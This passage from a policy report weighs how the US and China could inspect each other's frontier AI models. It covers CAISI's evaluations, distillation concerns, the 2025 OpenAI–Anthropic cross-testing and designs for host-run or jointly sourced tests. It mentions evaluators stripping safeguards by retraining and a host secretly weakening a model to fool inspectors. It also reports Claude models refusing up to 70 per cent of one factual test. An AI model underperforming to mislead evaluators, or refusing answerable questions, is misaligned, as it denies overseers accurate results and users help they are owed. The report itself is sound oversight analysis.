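American evaluators do not need permission to test many leading Chinese models, because the developers publish the weights. In April 2026 CAISI tested one of these models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the most advanced models (CAISI, 2026). The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five areas (Digital Today, 2026) and found that the model performed at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

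CAISI also tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model did worse on hacking and software tasks than leading American models, including older ones such as GPT-5. CAISI found heavy censorship in its Chinese answers but relatively little in its English, Spanish and Arabic ones. CAISI also found that, a month after release, the model had less than 5 per cent as many Hugging Face downloads as gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, had at the same age.

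These evaluations show how much outsiders can do with a downloaded model. They also mix questions of danger with questions of trade, such as how often a model is downloaded, which doesn't show whether it can help an attacker. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said the results showed that "American AI dominates", according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The measurements may be sound, but a Chinese company would have good reason to fear that its inspection results would be used to promote American products. A joint agency would have to leave out prices, market share and rankings.

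The eight-month estimate is also based only on publicly released models. If DeepSeek or OpenAI had a stronger model for its own staff, CAISI's comparison would not include it.

Chinese institutions also test American models. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which reports tests of models from both countries for dangers including hacking, deception and help with biological weapons. The laboratory used a yellow line for early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk. No model crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. It set these thresholds itself, and an American evaluator might have set them differently.

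The most capable American models are available only through an interface, which puts Chinese testers at a disadvantage.

| | Model with public weights | Model behind an interface |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the computers | The evaluator | The developer |
| Can the developer see the questions? | No | Usually |
| Can the evaluator remove the safeguards? | Often, by retraining the model | Only with the developer's help |
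| Can the developer end the testing? | No | Yes |

American companies also publish some weights and Chinese companies keep some models closed, but the difference between the two countries still affects what each government would gain from an agreement. American evaluators would mainly want to see the models that Chinese companies keep closed, while Chinese evaluators would gain from proper access even to American models already on sale. Beijing could strengthen its bargaining position by encouraging its companies to stop publishing weights, which would leave everyone else knowing less about Chinese AI.

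#### Copying and the 2026 suspension

American companies have a reason to limit even ordinary access to their models, because a developer can put millions of questions to a competitor's model and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

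An inspection would collect far fewer answers. If evaluators gave a model 100 tasks, allowed ten attempts at each, and each attempt took 100 exchanges, they would produce

100 × 10 × 100 = 100,000 exchanges,

or about 0.6 per cent of the number in Anthropic's complaint. Answers from a model with its safeguards off might be worth more to a copier than ordinary ones, but the agreement could set a limit on the number of exchanges and keep the full transcripts at the developer's site. Copying is therefore a good reason to restrict how evaluators use an interface, but a weak reason to refuse them one.

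Foreign access to Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026 over the worry that adversaries might get around the model's safeguards. That worry will be harder to address, because an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities also has to get around the safeguards or ask the developer to turn them off. Chinese inspectors would therefore be asking for what the suspension was meant to prevent, and an exemption that let them use the model only as ordinary customers do would not be enough.

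### What OpenAI and Anthropic allowed each other

In mid-2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and published the results that August. The two companies compete closely for customers and staff, so the exercise is useful evidence of what rivals will permit. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company ran its own tests through the other's API, and each relaxed some of the safeguards around its models for the other's testers.

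The tests found faults in both companies' models, and each company let the other publish them. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, such as requests for advice on making weapons. OpenAI reported that the Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes.

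But all the models were already on sale, and neither company gave the other its weights or let the other inspect the training of its next model. The companies also chose their own tests and were not checking compliance with an agreed limit, so neither could accuse the other of a breach. Both could also turn to the same government and courts if the other misused what it learned.

The relationship was still fragile. *Wired* reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, but that it would continue to allow access for safety testing. The same distinction would be valuable in an agreement between countries, so that a quarrel over trade or copying could not end inspections.

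American and Chinese companies could try the same exercise with models that are already public. This would carry little risk of revealing secrets, and the evaluators would find out whether they could agree on what a result meant. But the exercise would not show whether either country would let the other examine its unreleased models, where an inspection would add the most to what each can already find out.

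### Testing without handing over the model

#### Tests run by the host

The arrangement closest to Resende would leave the host in charge of its own machines. Evaluators would visit the developer, check the model's fingerprint and hand over a set of tasks. The developer's engineers would run the tasks while the evaluators watched. Both sides would then seal the transcripts in a safe at the site and open them only if someone disputed the score.

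This protects the weights well, but the evaluators have to trust equipment that the host controls. The host could secretly weaken the model by changing the software that passes it questions and returns its answers. To detect this, evaluators could mix in tasks that the developer's older models solve reliably. If the new model failed these, the developer would need to explain why.

The host also sees the tasks, so they are unsafe to reuse. In the earlier illustration, a secretariat checked 40 models a year with 100 tasks each, so it would need 4,000 new tasks every year. That is a lot of work for a staff of 20, and the two governments would probably have to pay universities to write the tasks.

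#### A neutral site

A neutral site would give the evaluators more control. The developer would send its model to a secure building in a country such as Switzerland, where staff trusted by both sides would run the tests on machines that both had examined. Neither country would see the other's tasks or weights.

ABACC does something similar when it sends a Brazilian sample to an Argentine laboratory. But the laboratory can learn little about how the plant works from a few grams of uranium, whereas a developer that sends a model for testing hands over the whole product. A building that held the most advanced American and Chinese models would attract spies from many countries, including its host. American export rules might also forbid the transfer. The developer could instead keep the model at home and connect it to the site through an interface, but the evaluators would again depend on machines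 they did not control.

A neutral site therefore looks better suited to settling disputes about older models than to routine tests of new ones. It could also store the tasks and the sealed results, which would be much less dangerous to lose.

#### Agreed tests

The two countries could each write half of a large pool of test tasks. The secretariat would draw some at random after the developer had recorded its model's fingerprint. If the pool held 2,000 tasks and a developer had learned 200 of them, it would recognise on average only 10 in a test of 100, and it could not change the model after seeing the test.

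Joint tests would also help with dangerous subjects, because the two sides could agree on harmless substitutes. They might plant artificial flaws in software written for the test, so that a successful attack would reveal nothing about real systems. In biology, questions about harmless microbes could test some of the same laboratory skills as questions about dangerous ones. The substitutes would be less realistic, and a model might do well on them without being able to carry out an attack. But neither government would have to show the other its classified tests, which each could still run on its own models.

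For a first agreement, the most practical approach is probably for the host to run the tests, with tasks drawn from a joint pool and fingerprints to identify the model. The weights would never leave the developer, and each government would learn little beyond whether a model had passed. Developers would still have to let foreign evaluators into a room near their most valuable product, and some will refuse.

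The agreement should therefore say what happens when a host hides too much. The IAEA's glossary lists denying or restricting access that inspectors have a right to as a possible anomaly, alongside missing material and damaged seals. An AI secretariat could treat restricted access the same way. A developer that wanted to hide its training records would have to offer another way to check the claim, and if the evaluators found the alternative inadequate, they would report that they could not confirm the claim. Brazil kept its bearings covered, but the IAEA agreed to this only after Brazil gave the inspectors something else to look at.
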